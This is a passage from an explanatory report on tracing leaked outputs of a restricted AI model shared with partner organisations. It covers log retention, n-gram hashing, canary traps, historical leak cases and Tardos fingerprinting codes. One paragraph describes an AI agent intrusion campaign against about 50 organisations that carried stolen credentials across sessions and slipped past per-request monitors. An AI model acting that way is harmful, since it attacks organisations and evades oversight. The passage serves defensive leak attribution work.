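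Nobody has published figures on how long leaked Mythos outputs take to surface, so this estimate assumes an average delay of 90 days and a constant chance of surfacing each day. On that assumption, 28% of leaks surface within 30 days and about 98% within a year. The provider could trace fewer than 28% under a 30-day limit, because it still has to recognise the text and run the search before the entry expires. The Mythos Preview intrusion became public after two weeks, which would have left Anthropic about 16 days to secure the earliest records under the current rule.

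Anthropic keeps data for longer if its systems flag them or a safety investigation covers them, but these exceptions won't help much in tracing leaks. Anthropic's systems are unlikely to flag a bank's approved search for flaws in its own software, and the leak happens later, when someone copies the resulting report into an email.

Some products keep conversations for longer. By default, Anthropic keeps chat content in Claude Enterprise, its subscription for organisations, until the organisation or its members delete it. This can help trace a leaker who doesn't delete the chat, but a careful one can delete it, wait out the 30-day minimum and then publish.

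Anthropic could make leaks easier to trace by storing Mythos outputs for longer, much as the NSA's stored print records led investigators to Reality Winner in 2017. If all partners together received 10 billion words a day, a year of text would take up about 22 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. But a year of outputs would include descriptions of many flaws in important software, some still unfixed, and perhaps working attacks, so a leak of the archive would be far worse than the leaks it helped trace.

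### Logs in the partner's hands

Customer-held logs are most useful when an outsider has stolen a login. The customer's security team can phone the account's owner and check office entry records to find out within minutes whether the person was at work. Pogorelec describes an operation, which Anthropic documented in September, in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations, passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that checks each request separately would easily miss this pattern.

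Customers' own logs can also help when an employee leaks on their own. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so a bank that keeps its logs for seven years could trace a leak long after Anthropic had deleted its copy at 30 days. But the bank would have to know to look. If Anthropic found an anonymous Mythos report on a forum, it would have to ask each partner to search, which could mean sending working attack code to 200 organisations, and some of them might not search thoroughly.

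If the partner itself leaked the outputs, it also controls the evidence. It manages the storage, the keys and the access rules, and may be able to delete the records under its own policy. The alerts contain no text to compare with the leak. OpenAI's customers can choose whether to share content to support an investigation, so a guilty one would refuse. A provider could cut off any partner that refuses, since ending access takes little proof, but this would punish some partners whose lawyers had good reasons to refuse.

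A technical fix may be possible, because the provider's software already reads the customer's stored conversations to monitor them. The same software could search for a leaked passage and report only whether it was there. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, describes tools that would make such a search easier to trust. Confidential computing protects data even from the people who operate the machine, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running. He lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. The search would find nothing if the partner had already deleted the records.

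### Keeping hashes after deleting the text

A provider could delete the text and keep hashes of it, which are short numbers computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives an unrelated one. The only practical way to recover the text from a good hash is to guess it and check whether the guess gives the same hash.

One hash per answer would match only a complete, unaltered copy, which few leakers would post. It is better to hash every run of eight consecutive words and keep only some of the hashes, say those divisible by ten. This choice depends only on the words, so the provider picks the same runs when it processes the leaked copy. A 1,000-word report has 993 such runs, so the provider would store about 99 hashes, each with an account number and a time.

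The hashes need to be long enough to make accidental matches unlikely. At 10 billion words a day, the provider would store about 365 billion hashes a year. With 32-bit hashes, which allow about 4.3 billion different values, each hash from the leaked report would match about 85 stored ones by accident. With 64-bit hashes, the chance of any accidental match for the whole report is about two in a million. A year of 64-bit hashes, with the account numbers and times, would take up about 6 terabytes.

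This method can still work after substantial editing. If someone changes three words in ten at random, each eight-word run has a 0.7⁸, or about 6%, chance of staying intact. Five or six of the 99 hashes would still match, which would be strong evidence if they all pointed to one account. The method fails if someone translates the report or has another language model rewrite it thoroughly, since few eight-word runs would survive. Krishna and colleagues' similarity search could handle some rewriting of this kind, but it needs either the stored text or a detailed numerical summary of its meaning, which reveals more than a hash does.

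Short code is the other weak point. A 40-word program has only 33 runs and would leave three or four hashes, and renaming a few variables could remove them all. Common code leaves the same hashes under many accounts, so the provider should discard any run that several accounts received, along with standard licence text and quotations from public documents.

Hashes still leave some privacy risk. Someone who stole the store could guess a sentence, hash it and find out whether a particular bank had received it. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, so the provider should keep the key away from the store. Customers would also want to know whether hashes are compatible with zero data retention. OpenAI's terms exclude customer content from its monitoring logs under zero retention and treat metadata separately, but they don't mention hashes of outputs.

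A hash of each complete answer could make customer-held logs harder to falsify. The provider would keep the hash and the time, and the partner would keep the text. If the partner later handed over its log, the provider could recompute every hash and see whether anyone had changed or removed an answer. The partner could still claim to have lost its records, but the provider would know how many were missing and from which days. If the partner also received a copy of each hash when the answer was generated, it could show that the hash of any incriminating answer the provider invented later was new.

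## Leaked documents: Tesla emails, Reality Winner, Rooney v Vardy and Genius

When a provider has deleted its logs, or a suspected partner holds them, the best remaining evidence may be in the leaked text itself. Companies and governments had this problem with ordinary documents long before AI.

A canary trap gives each suspect a slightly different version of a document, so that the version that leaks points to one person. Film studios do something similar with the copies they send to awards voters. The name comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, in which Jack Ryan writes six versions of every summary paragraph in a secret report and gives each of the 96 copies its own combination. He mentions over a thousand possible combinations, which fits a report with four summary paragraphs (6⁴ = 1,296). He makes the paragraphs lurid so that a reporter will want to quote them word for word.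 One quoted paragraph narrows the 96 copies to about 16, and two narrow them to about three. Three quoted paragraphs have 216 possible combinations, enough to identify a single copy if Ryan assigned them well.

British counter-intelligence officers used a related method, which the former MI5 officer Peter Wright described in his memoir *Spycatcher*, also from 1987. They called it a barium meal, after the liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray of the digestive tract. The officers told a suspected double agent, and nobody else, an invented secret, such as the location of a dead drop (a hiding place where spies leave things for each other). If someone then disturbed the hiding place, the suspect had probably passed the secret on. Unlike a canary trap that varies the wording, a barium meal works even if the leaker paraphrases the secret.

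### Tesla's one or two spaces

In 2008 the blog Valleywag published a letter from a "Tesla insider" saying the company had only about $9 million in cash. Four days later a Tesla employee apologised for writing it. When someone on Twitter asked Elon Musk in October 2022 how Tesla had found the leaker, he replied, as quoted by NDTV, that everyone had received what looked like the same email, but each copy had its own pattern of one or two spaces between sentences, "forming a binary signature that identified the leaker".

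Each gap between sentences carries one bit, so an email with n gaps has 2ⁿ possible versions. Tesla reportedly had under 400 employees at the time. The Intercept (2022) calculated that nine sentences would be enough to give each of them a different version, because 2⁹ is 512. That figure counts a space after the last sentence, which no reader would see and software can easily drop. Nine sentences have only eight gaps, which gives 256 versions, so Tesla would have needed ten sentences.

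| Recipients | Gaps needed for a unique copy | Shortest email | Suspects left if the leak quotes only three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 9 sentences | About 50 |
| 400 | 9 | 10 sentences | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 13 sentences | About 750 |
| 500,000 | 19 | 20 sentences | About 125,000 |

The shortest possible email carries the highest risk of incriminating the wrong person. With 400 employees and only 512 possible patterns, changing one gap turns an employee's pattern into a colleague's about 78% of the time, so an email program that drops a single extra space would probably implicate someone innocent. With 20 gaps and randomly assigned patterns, the same error would match a colleague about 0.04% of the time.

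Musk's story may not be how Tesla caught anyone. The Intercept points out that Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk gives a different version, in which Musk retyped the letter, printed it, and searched the printer logs for a document of the same size. The Sunday Times and Gawker both reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier. The spacing story also fits the leak poorly. The employee wrote the published letter, so it would have contained Tesla's spacing only if the employee had pasted in a company email. Web browsers normally display two ordinary spaces in a row as one, so readers of a blog wouldn't have seen the pattern, though it might have survived in the page's code. Musk may have been remembering a different leak.

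Gawker reported in 2009 that Musk had set a later trap by sending each employee a slightly different email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. Tesla's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could now compare versions and see the differences. They could also leak the lawyer's copy, which would have been traced to him.

Retyping a document removes spacing patterns, slightly altered fonts and lookalike characters but preserves word choice, so The Intercept advised journalists to avoid quoting a leaked document at all if they can't compare several copies.

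A provider could easily add layout marks, such as a few extra spaces at the ends of lines, to a model's answers. It could do this even where the model has little choice of words, as in a dozen lines of attack code. But a partner can ask for a table or plain text, its programmers' tools tidy up code automatically, and its own software may reformat every answer before anyone reads it. Many outputs would therefore lose their marks without anyone trying to remove them.

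### Reality Winner and the six people who printed

Reality Winner was a contractor with a top-secret clearance at a US government facility in Georgia. On May 9, 2017, she printed a classified National Security Agency report that was about four days old and later mailed it to The Intercept. The outlet contacted the agency on May 30 about a forthcoming story and gave it a copy of the report. The agency told the FBI on June 1, and Winner confessed at her home two days later.

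In *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, FBI agent Garrick (2017) described how the agency traced the leaked copy to Winner. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency checked who had accessed the report since its publication and found that six people had printed it. It then searched those six people's desk computers and found emails with the outlet only on Winner's.

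The print records were the most useful evidence because they narrowed everyone with access to six people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*, a search warrant affidavit described the emails as a request for a podcast transcription service and a reply confirming it. The emails were weaker evidence because they showed only that Winner knew the outlet, not that she had sent it a secret report. They gave the FBI a reason to question her, and her confession established that she was the leaker.

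The leaked pages also carried printer tracking dots. The Salt Lake Tribune (2017) describes them as barely visible yellow dots, less than a millimetre across, that nearly every colour printer on the market adds in a repeating pattern. They encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. On the security blog Errata Security (2017), Robert Graham used a tool built by EFF, a digital rights group, to decode the dots as 6:20 on May 9, 2017, and a ten-digit serial number. EFF wrote that the dots could have played a role in Winner's arrest.

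Garrick didn't mention the dots, but he wrote that he had left out some of what he knew, so his silence doesn't prove that nobody used them. The steps he did describe were enough to find Winner without the dots.

Still, the dots could have supplied better evidence than the emails. The print records show that Winner and five other people printed the report. The dots are on the leaked copy, so comparing their serial number and time with the print records would probably have identified which of the six print jobs produced it. Without those records, the dots identify a printer that many employees may share.

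A tip and the early discovery of the leak also helped the investigators. The outlet's reporter had sent pictures of the pages to a second contractor and mentioned that they came with an Augusta, Georgia postmark, and the contractor told the agency. The agency learned of the leak only 21 days after Winner printed the report on May 9. If it had deleted its print records after 30 days, as Anthropic normally deletes prompts and outputs, the record of her printing would have lasted nine more days.

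A provider could follow the same order and search its logs before it tests any marks. Attribution is harder when a leak describes a software flaw that several partners asked about, in words that no longer match any logged answer. If six accounts asked, the provider can test only those six, and a false-flag rate of about 1 in 600 per test keeps the total risk within 1%. Testing all 200 partners would require a rate of 1 in 20,000, which a short text is much less likely to meet.

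Model users have some control over what the log records because they write the requests, whereas recipients of a report can't change how the agency recorded their print jobs. Someone planning a leak can spread questions over several weeks, ask for fragments and assemble the answer elsewhere, or ask about ten flaws so that the important one doesn't stand out. The log would still contain everything, but a search for the leaked passage might not find it.

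### Coleen Rooney's invented stories

Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, suspected that someone who could see her private Instagram account was passing her posts to The Sun, a British newspaper. *Rebekah Vardy v Coleen Rooney*, by the barristers' chambers 5RB, explains that Rooney posted several fake stories to find out who. She also limited who could see them until only one account was left, which belonged to Rebekah Vardy, the wife of another footballer.

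In August 2019, The Sun reported that Rooney had travelled to Mexico to look into a treatment for choosing a baby's sex, citing "a source" and "pals". On October 2, Rooney posted another false story, that her basement had flooded. ITV News' *The Instagram posts at the centre of the Wagatha Christie libel trial* (2022) reports Rooney's evidence that only Vardy's account had viewed this post. On October 9, Rooney publicly accused Vardy's account.

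The Sun wrote its own articles, so a trap based on wording or spacing would probably have failed, but the invented flood still appeared because it was the story itself. Invented facts are also easier to trace than true ones. If Rooney's basement had really flooded, a plumber or a neighbour could have told the paper. Because it hadn't, the story almost certainly came from her post. The main alternatives to Vardy as the source were that someone had seen the post through Rooney's own phone, or that someone else was using Vardy's account.

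Vardy sued for libel. A person sued for libel in England can win by proving that the accusation is substantially true, so the court first had to decide what Rooney had accused Vardy of. Rooney argued that her post meant only that there were reasonable grounds to suspect Vardy, but the judge, Warby (2020), ruled in *Vardy v Rooney* that it meant Vardy herself had regularly and frequently informed The Sun over a period of years. Rooney therefore had to prove much more than that a fake story had passed through one account.

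Rooney's trap couldn't prove that on its own. The court ruled against Vardy, relying heavily on messages between her and her agent, Caroline Watt, who did not testify. The summary of the judgment, the High Court's *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), lists eight posts disclosed to The Sun. Watt probably passed each one to a journalist, and Vardy knew, approved and took an active part. The judge also found that the loss of Vardy's and Watt's original WhatsApp messages was deliberate, and inferred that the missing data would have supported Rooney's account of the sex-selection and basement posts.

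Three stories came up in the argument over what Rooney's post meant: the Mexico trip, a return to television, and the flood. The television story isn't among the eight in the summary. A planted story can appear in print without being proven a leak, even if it was shown to only one account.

The law firm Wiggin notes that the judge considered Vardy's part in the leaks "unthinking" rather than a planned business practice. A trap can't show whether a leak was unthinking or planned, which matters when a provider is deciding whether to retrain a partner's staff or end the partner's access.

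Rooney also argued that publishing her accusation was in the public interest. The court rejected this defence, partly because she had given Vardy no chance to respond first. An AI provider can avoid this mistake by showing its evidence to the partner before naming the partner to anyone else. If the provider announces that a leaked report came from a bank's account, readers will probably conclude that the bank leaked it, even if someone used a stolen login.

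### Fake voters in Alberta

Elections Alberta, the Canadian province's elections agency, used planted facts on a larger scale in 2026. It gives political parties copies of the voter list and adds features to each copy that identify its recipient, according to its *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026). The agency's lawyer said in court that these features include fake names.

In April an anonymous tip led investigators to a searchable online database run by the Centurion Project, a group campaigning for Alberta's independence. They matched the fake names in it to the copy of the list that the Republican Party of Alberta had received in 2025. A judge ordered the database offline on April 30. The lawyer, as quoted by Global News, still didn't know whether someone in the party had handed the list over or whether "somebody picked it up" from a desk. The judge therefore also ordered both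 organisations to name everyone they had given the list to.

The fake names traced the leak to a party within days, but they didn't detect it, because someone had to tell the agency where to look. Elections Alberta had known about possible misuse a few weeks earlier but hadn't opened an investigation because a 2025 law required stronger evidence first, as it explained in its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026). The justice minister's office denied that the law was to blame. Several investigations, including one by the federal police, were still under way in December, according to Farrell's *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (2026). An AI provider can write a lower threshold into its contracts, so that it can start asking questions on reasonable suspicion and needs strong proof only to make an accusation.

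The agency now also checks whether any of the fake names appear on petitions, which would suggest that someone had copied signatures from the list.

### Planting facts when the recipient asks the questions

A voter list is well suited to hiding invented facts because it has about 2.9 million entries, nobody reads them all, and a fake voter does little harm. The agency also decides what goes on the list, just as Rooney chose her own stories and could pick ones that The Sun would want.

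The partner, not the AI provider, chooses the subject, reads the answer closely and often tests it. Code with an invented function name fails the first time someone runs it. A suspicious user can ask the same question from two accounts and look for details that change, or ask a second model to check every claim. Answers vary even when nothing is planted, so a difference wouldn't prove that the provider had planted anything, but it would show a leaker which details to remove.

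One way around this is to mark details that are arbitrary anyway. Researchers who report a flaw often include a harmless demonstration that writes a short message to a file to show that the attack worked. Any message will do, so the provider's software could choose a different one for each account without misleading anybody. Eight random characters from the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f allow about 4.3 billion messages. Made-up test data allows even more variation. If a partner asks for 50 fictional customers to test a database, the model has to invent the names anyway.

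A leaker who suspects these details can easily replace them, either by changing the message in seconds or by telling the model in advance which names to use. Criminals also want the attack more than the test data, and may keep only the lines that carry it out. The method works best against a leaker who passes on whole files without reading them, including one who uses them to train another model, which can sometimes reproduce the planted strings.

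A provider that already suspects one partner could run something closer to a barium meal by inventing a minor security notice, sending it only to that partner's account, and watching for it elsewhere. The provider would regain control of the subject, but the notice would have to be false without leading anyone to change a working system. The test would also miss a leaker who only passes on answers to their own questions.

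### Genius and the apostrophes

Genius is a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. Google displays lyrics in boxes above its search results, and Genius noticed that some of them matched its own transcriptions character for character. In August 2016, it began mixing curly and straight apostrophes in certain songs so that, read as the dots and dashes of Morse code, they spelled "REDHANDED". Brodie (2020), the first judge to rule on *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC*, summarised these events from Genius's complaint.

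The word takes 22 dots and dashes. If every apostrophe in an unrelated transcription were chosen by coin toss, the pattern would appear by chance about once in 4.2 million songs. The real chance is probably lower, since most people's software uses one kind of apostrophe throughout. The match was strong evidence that the text had come from Genius, but it didn't show who had taken it. Google eventually named LyricFind, a Canadian company that supplied it with lyrics, as the source of the examples Genius had sent.

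Genius's complaint also says the "REDHANDED" pattern disappeared from Google's boxes around June 16, 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported Genius's accusations and the trap became public. According to the complaint, Genius then secretly made a second pattern that spelled "GENIUS". It put the old pattern in one group of songs, the new one in another, and both in a third. The new pattern appeared in Google's boxes for the second and third groups, and the old one did not appear for any group.

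This was a well-designed test, because both patterns would have vanished if a supplier had either converted all apostrophes to one kind or stopped copying from Genius. The result suggests that someone had removed the published pattern on purpose and kept copying. Google replied that its data partners had assured it they didn't take lyrics from Genius. The case ended before any court examined the evidence, so these remain Genius's allegations. Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying* argues that the facts didn't show that Google had copied anything.

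An AI provider could use the same design by announcing one mark and keeping a second secret. If a leaked text carries the secret mark but not the announced one, somebody has probably tried to hide the text's origin. That would count heavily against a partner who claims the leak was accidental. The provider can run this test only once, because publishing the result reveals the second mark.

Genius lost in court because the US Copyright Act blocks state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Songwriters and music publishers usually own the copyright in lyrics, and Genius displayed them under licence. It sued under state law for breach of its website's terms and for unfair competition, and Brodie dismissed the case in August 2020. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022), an order that doesn't set a binding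 precedent. The appeal judges assumed that Genius's factual allegations were true, so better proof of copying wouldn't have changed the outcome. ML Genius Holdings, which now owns the site, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and argued that at least five other federal appeals courts would have allowed the contract claim. The Supreme Court declined in 2023.

Genius published its lyrics on a website that anyone could open, while a restricted model's provider gives partners access under negotiated agreements. The appeal judges noted that the Copyright Act doesn't block unfair-competition claims based on trade secrets or on breach of a confidential relationship. A contract that makes outputs confidential and says who may receive them therefore gives the provider a better claim than Genius had.

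That claim weakens as the text spreads. A vulnerability report stops being secret once a software maintainer publishes the flaw, which is what partners intend. AI companies' terms also commonly give customers the rights to what the model writes for them, so a provider may have no copyright to enforce. The provider can sue a partner that broke the contract, but it may have no claim against a stranger who copied the report from a forum.

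## Watermarked Oscar screeners and the problem of colluding recipients

Every visitor to Genius saw the same hidden apostrophes, so the pattern could show only that someone had copied the lyrics. Film studios mark each recipient's copy of a screener differently. Screeners are copies of new films that studios send to awards voters every winter, often while the films are still in cinemas.

The MPAA, the studios' trade association, banned screeners in September 2003 because so many high-quality pirate copies came from them. As Grossman explains in *Screening the Screeners*, a 2005 law article, the MPAA partly reversed the ban within a month. It let studios send films to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, but only on VHS tape and only to members who signed a contract. Members risked immediate expulsion if their tapes ended up with pirates. Many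 tapes also carried an invisible watermark identifying the intended recipient.

### Carmine Caridi and the seven films

Carmine Caridi, an actor in *The Godfather Part II*, signed the contract in October 2003, promising to know where his screeners were at all times and not to let them leave his home or office. By January, pirate copies of that season's films were on the internet. The watermarks in seven of them pointed to Caridi, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty* (2004), and he admitted sending his tapes to Russell Sprague in Illinois.

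The watermarks showed that the seven pirate copies came from tapes made for Caridi. Seven matches make a technical error very unlikely. If each misread mark pointed to one of 5,000 voters at random, the chance that seven misread marks would all point to the same person would be (1/5,000)⁶, far below one in a billion billion. But the matches don't rule out a thief taking tapes from Caridi's letterbox, because theft would have produced the same matches.

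Other evidence closed that gap. In *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote that Caridi signed for his tape of *The Last Samurai* in person and that Sprague gave him address labels and courier account numbers for sending the tapes on. The Associated Press reported that investigators found 36 original screener tapes in Caridi's apartment. According to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), they seized copying equipment and hundreds of screeners at Sprague's home.

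The FBI also found that Caridi had been sending Sprague about 60 films a year for at least three years. Nobody caught him until the first season of the new watermarks. His habits hadn't changed, so this is fairly strong evidence that the watermarks were the reason he was caught.

The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, TV Technology reported in *Academy boots actor involved in screener controversy*. Warner Bros. won $300,000 from him, the maximum for deliberate infringement of two films, and with a second studio's case he owed more than $600,000 in damages and legal fees. Caridi said that Sprague had put the films online without his knowledge, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004). The contract forbade Caridi to give the tapes to anyone, so this was no defence under it. Caridi never responded to the Warner Bros. lawsuit, so the court took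 the studio's factual allegations as true and nobody challenged the watermark evidence in that case. Sprague pleaded guilty to one felony count of copyright infringement, covering more than 200 screeners, and died in his cell before sentencing.

### Discs that went astray

In December 2015, pirates released Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* days before it opened in cinemas. A watermark in the pirate copy identified it as a disc sent to Andrew Kosove, who co-ran the production company Alcon Entertainment. Kosove said he had never seen the disc and promised his own investigation alongside the FBI's (The Guardian, *The Hateful Eight piracy leak traced to DVD sent to Hollywood producer*, 2015).

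Kosove's account could be true even if the watermark correctly identified the disc as his. According to The Next Web's *Pirated movie traced to Hollywood executive* (2015), an office assistant had signed for the delivery, so anyone who handled the post or passed the assistant's desk could have taken the disc. The FBI had to trace the disc from there, and the press doesn't seem to have reported what it found. The evidence in Caridi's case was a signature, tapes in his apartment and an admission, while in Kosove's it was a watermark and a delivery slip signed by someone else.

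Two other leaks from the same season suggest that this gap is common. Warner Bros. traced pirate copies of *Creed* and *In the Heart of the Sea* to a client of the talent agency Innovative Artists. According to the studio's complaint, as summarised by Courthouse News, the agency was supposed to forward the discs to the client but instead copied the films to a shared Google Drive folder and gave access to managers, relatives, friends and others outside the agency. The watermark therefore identified a client who, by the studio's account, was not behind the copying. The agency's download log was more useful, but it listed more than 20 users who had downloaded the films over five days. The agency apologised for "improper sharing" and later settled.

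The third leak was of *The Revenant*. William Morarity, who worked on a studio lot, copied a screener without permission and uploaded it six days before the film's limited release. More than a million people were able to download it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Lancaster Man Admits Illegally Uploading Screeners of ‘The Revenant’* (2016) doesn't explain how the FBI found him. A recipient mark in that copy could have led investigators to the screener's intended recipient, who wasn't Morarity.

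The Academy's contract partly closed this gap. Members promised to keep track of their tapes, so a pirate copy with a member's mark was evidence that the member had broken that promise, even if somebody else made the copy. An AI provider can write the same duty into its agreements.

### Whether marking reduced leaks

Grossman expected the marks to deter leaks if prosecutors made examples of the people they caught. The best figures offer limited support for this. They come from Andy Baio, a writer who has tracked online copies of Oscar-nominated films since the 2003 awards.

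According to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*, screeners of 89% of the nominated films leaked in 2003, and the same share leaked in 2004, the first season with the new marks. This doesn't count against deterrence, because Caridi was expelled only in February 2004, after that season's leaks. The share later fell. By the day the Academy announced its nominations, 41% of screeners had leaked in 2010 and 38% in 2011. Silicon Florist (2012) noted that Baio wrote that year that the MPAA seemed to be winning, but he wasn't sure why.

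By 2021 the share of nominated films that leaked as screeners was below 10%. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* suggests that shorter gaps between cinema and home release, along with streaming premieres, probably mattered more than security. That seems right, because pirates have little reason to use a screener when they can copy a retail disc or a stream. In 2015, only 33% of nominated films leaked as screeners, but 34 of the 36 were available in some pirated form. Academy members also began watching films on a streaming platform, which left fewer discs to steal. Even so, TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025) reported new leaks.

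The marks may well have deterred some voters, but these percentages don't separate that effect from the others. An AI provider should be cautious about expecting a similar decline from marking alone, since criminals who want attack code can't buy it legally a few weeks later.

### What recipients learn by comparing copies

All of these leaks appear to have started from one marked copy. Two recipients of the same film could make a leak harder to trace by comparing their copies. Any difference between the copies must be part of the mark. At each such point, the recipients can keep either version or alternate between them. Screeners do change hands in ways that would allow this. Warner Bros. alleged that Innovative Artists gave access to its folder to an assistant at another company who had supplied a screener the agency lacked.

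The computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw studied this problem in the 1990s. They assumed that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, because where all the copies agree, the colluders can't tell that there is a mark. They called this the marking assumption. It is reasonable for films if the watermark is good, because a pirate who degrades the whole picture to destroy unseen marks also makes the copy less valuable.

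A simple serial number fails under this assumption. Suppose a provider numbers its 200 partners and hides each number in a document as eight binary digits. Partner 101 has 01100101 and partner 105 has 01101001. When they compare copies, they find that only the fifth and sixth digits differ, which gives them four possible combinations. Two reproduce their own numbers. The other two give 01100001 and 01101101, which belong to partners 97 and 109. Even without knowing whose numbers these are, colluders who pick the two digits at random have an even chance of blaming someone innocent.

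Boneh and Shaw proved that no code can completely remove the risk of a false accusation when there are at least three recipients and two of them may collude. Suppose there are three recipients, and a leaked copy has, at every position, the version that at least two of them received. Any two of them could have made this copy, so whichever recipient the provider accuses may be innocent. The provider can only make a false accusation very unlikely, by using randomness that the colluders can't see.

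Their own code does this with blocks of positions. With four recipients there are three blocks. A's copy has the digit 1 in all three blocks, B's has 0 in the first block and 1 in the other two, C's has 1 only in the last block, and D's has 0 everywhere. The provider then scatters these positions through the document in a secret order. Suppose A, C and D collude without B. A has 1 in the first two blocks, and C and D have 0 in both, so they can't tell the first block's positions from the second's. Whatever they do, the two blocks will contain about the same share of 1s. If the leaked copy has far more 1s in the second block than in the first, B must have taken part.

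This code works, but it needs nearly one block per recipient, and each block must be long enough that a difference between neighbouring blocks is clearly not chance. For 200 recipients and a 1% risk of error, the code needs well over a hundred million positions. Boneh and Shaw found a shorter version for when only a few recipients collude, but its length grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of colluders.

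### Tardos's code

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a much shorter code. To use it, the provider first chooses c, the largest number of colluders the code should withstand, and ε, the acceptable chance of accusing any particular innocent recipient.

1. For each position in the document, the provider draws a secret number p between 0 and 1, called the bias. It uses the arcsine distribution, which makes values near 0 and 1 more common than values in the middle, and it cuts off the most extreme values.
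2. For each recipient, the provider tosses a weighted coin at every position. The recipient's copy gets a 1 there with probability p and a 0 otherwise. At a position with a bias of 0.01, about two of 200 recipients get a 1.
3. When a copy leaks, the provider gives every recipient a score. It looks only at the positions where the leaked copy has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1−p)/p) points, and a recipient who has a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)) points.
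4. The provider adds up each recipient's points and accuses everyone whose total is above 20·c·ln(1/ε).

A match earns more points the rarer it is. If the leaked copy has a 1 at a position with a bias of 0.01, a recipient who also has a 1 gains about 9.95 points, and one who has a 0 loses 0.1. At a bias of 0.5, the recipient gains or loses one point. Innocent recipients score zero on average.

Varying the bias matters because colluders could defeat a simpler scheme in which the provider uses a fair coin at every position and counts how often each recipient's copy agrees with the leaked one. Three colluders could do this by choosing the version that only one of them has wherever their copies differ. Their copies are all the same at a quarter of the positions, so all three agree with the leak there. At the other three quarters, only one of them does. Each colluder therefore agrees with the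 leaked copy at 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or half, of the positions, which is what an innocent recipient would score.

The same trick backfires with Tardos's biases. At a position where a 1 is rare, the colluder who has it gains nearly ten points when the group publishes it, and the other two lose a tenth of a point each. The colluders can't avoid such positions because they don't know the biases. Tardos chose the arcsine distribution so that, averaged over all biases, the colluders' free choices barely change their combined score. Almost all of that score comes from positions where they all have a 1 and, under the marking assumption, have to leave it in place.

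The code needs about 100·c²·ln(1/ε) positions. Suppose a provider with 200 partners wants to withstand five colluders and keep the total risk of a false accusation to one in a million. Dividing that risk by 200 gives an ε of 5 in a billion, and ln(1/ε) is about 19.1. The code then needs 100 × 25 × 19.1, or about 48,000 positions, and the threshold for an accusation is about 1,900 points. An innocent partner's score would typically fall within about 220 points of zero. The five colluders' scores would add up to about 15,000, or 3,000 each on average, so at least one would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

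The colluders can shift blame among themselves, for example by taking most of the document from one member's copy. The provider would then probably catch that member and could miss the other four, so accusing one partner doesn't clear the rest.

The code also fails fairly safely. If eight partners collude against a code built for five, the provider may not be able to accuse anyone, but innocent partners are no more likely to be accused, because the colluders don't know their digits and so can't imitate them. This protection depends on the provider keeping its table of biases and digits secret, since someone who stole the table could frame any partner.

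### Shorter codes

Tardos's constant of 100 is larger than necessary. In the example, an innocent partner would have to score nearly nine times the typical spread to be accused. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of about six times the spread is enough to keep the chance of a false accusation to 5 in a billion. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues found two ways to shorten the code. A distributor that can tolerate missing some leakers, while still protecting innocent recipients, can cut its length by more than half. Treating the scores as bell-shaped cuts the remaining length by about half. Together, these changes can make the code about five times shorter under typical conditions.

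Tardos's original score ignores every position where the leaked copy has a 0. Škorić and colleagues later changed it to use those positions too, and *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) combined this change with a tighter mathematical analysis. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), this lowers the constant to about 4.93 for large groups of colluders. The same paper reports that no code can get below 2 for large groups, and that nobody had found a practical code that reached 2.

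The table gives the number of positions needed for 200 partners and a total false-accusation risk of one in a million.

| Colluders | Tardos's original code | Five times shorter | Constant of 4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,600 | 1,500 | 380 |
| 3 | 17,200 | 3,400 | 850 |
| 5 | 47,800 | 9,600 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 191,000 | 38,000 | 9,400 |

The last column is optimistic, especially in the first rows, because the constant of 4.93 applies only to large groups, and small groups need a higher constant. Whichever code the provider uses, its length grows with the square of the number of colluders, so protecting against ten people takes a code four times as long as protecting against five. Making a false accusation a thousand times less likely adds only about a third to the length.

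### How much a report can carry

A two-hour film has about 173,000 frames, each a large picture that can hide part of a watermark. Even the original code for five colluders would need only one position every three or four frames, although a mark strong enough to survive re-recording may need more room.

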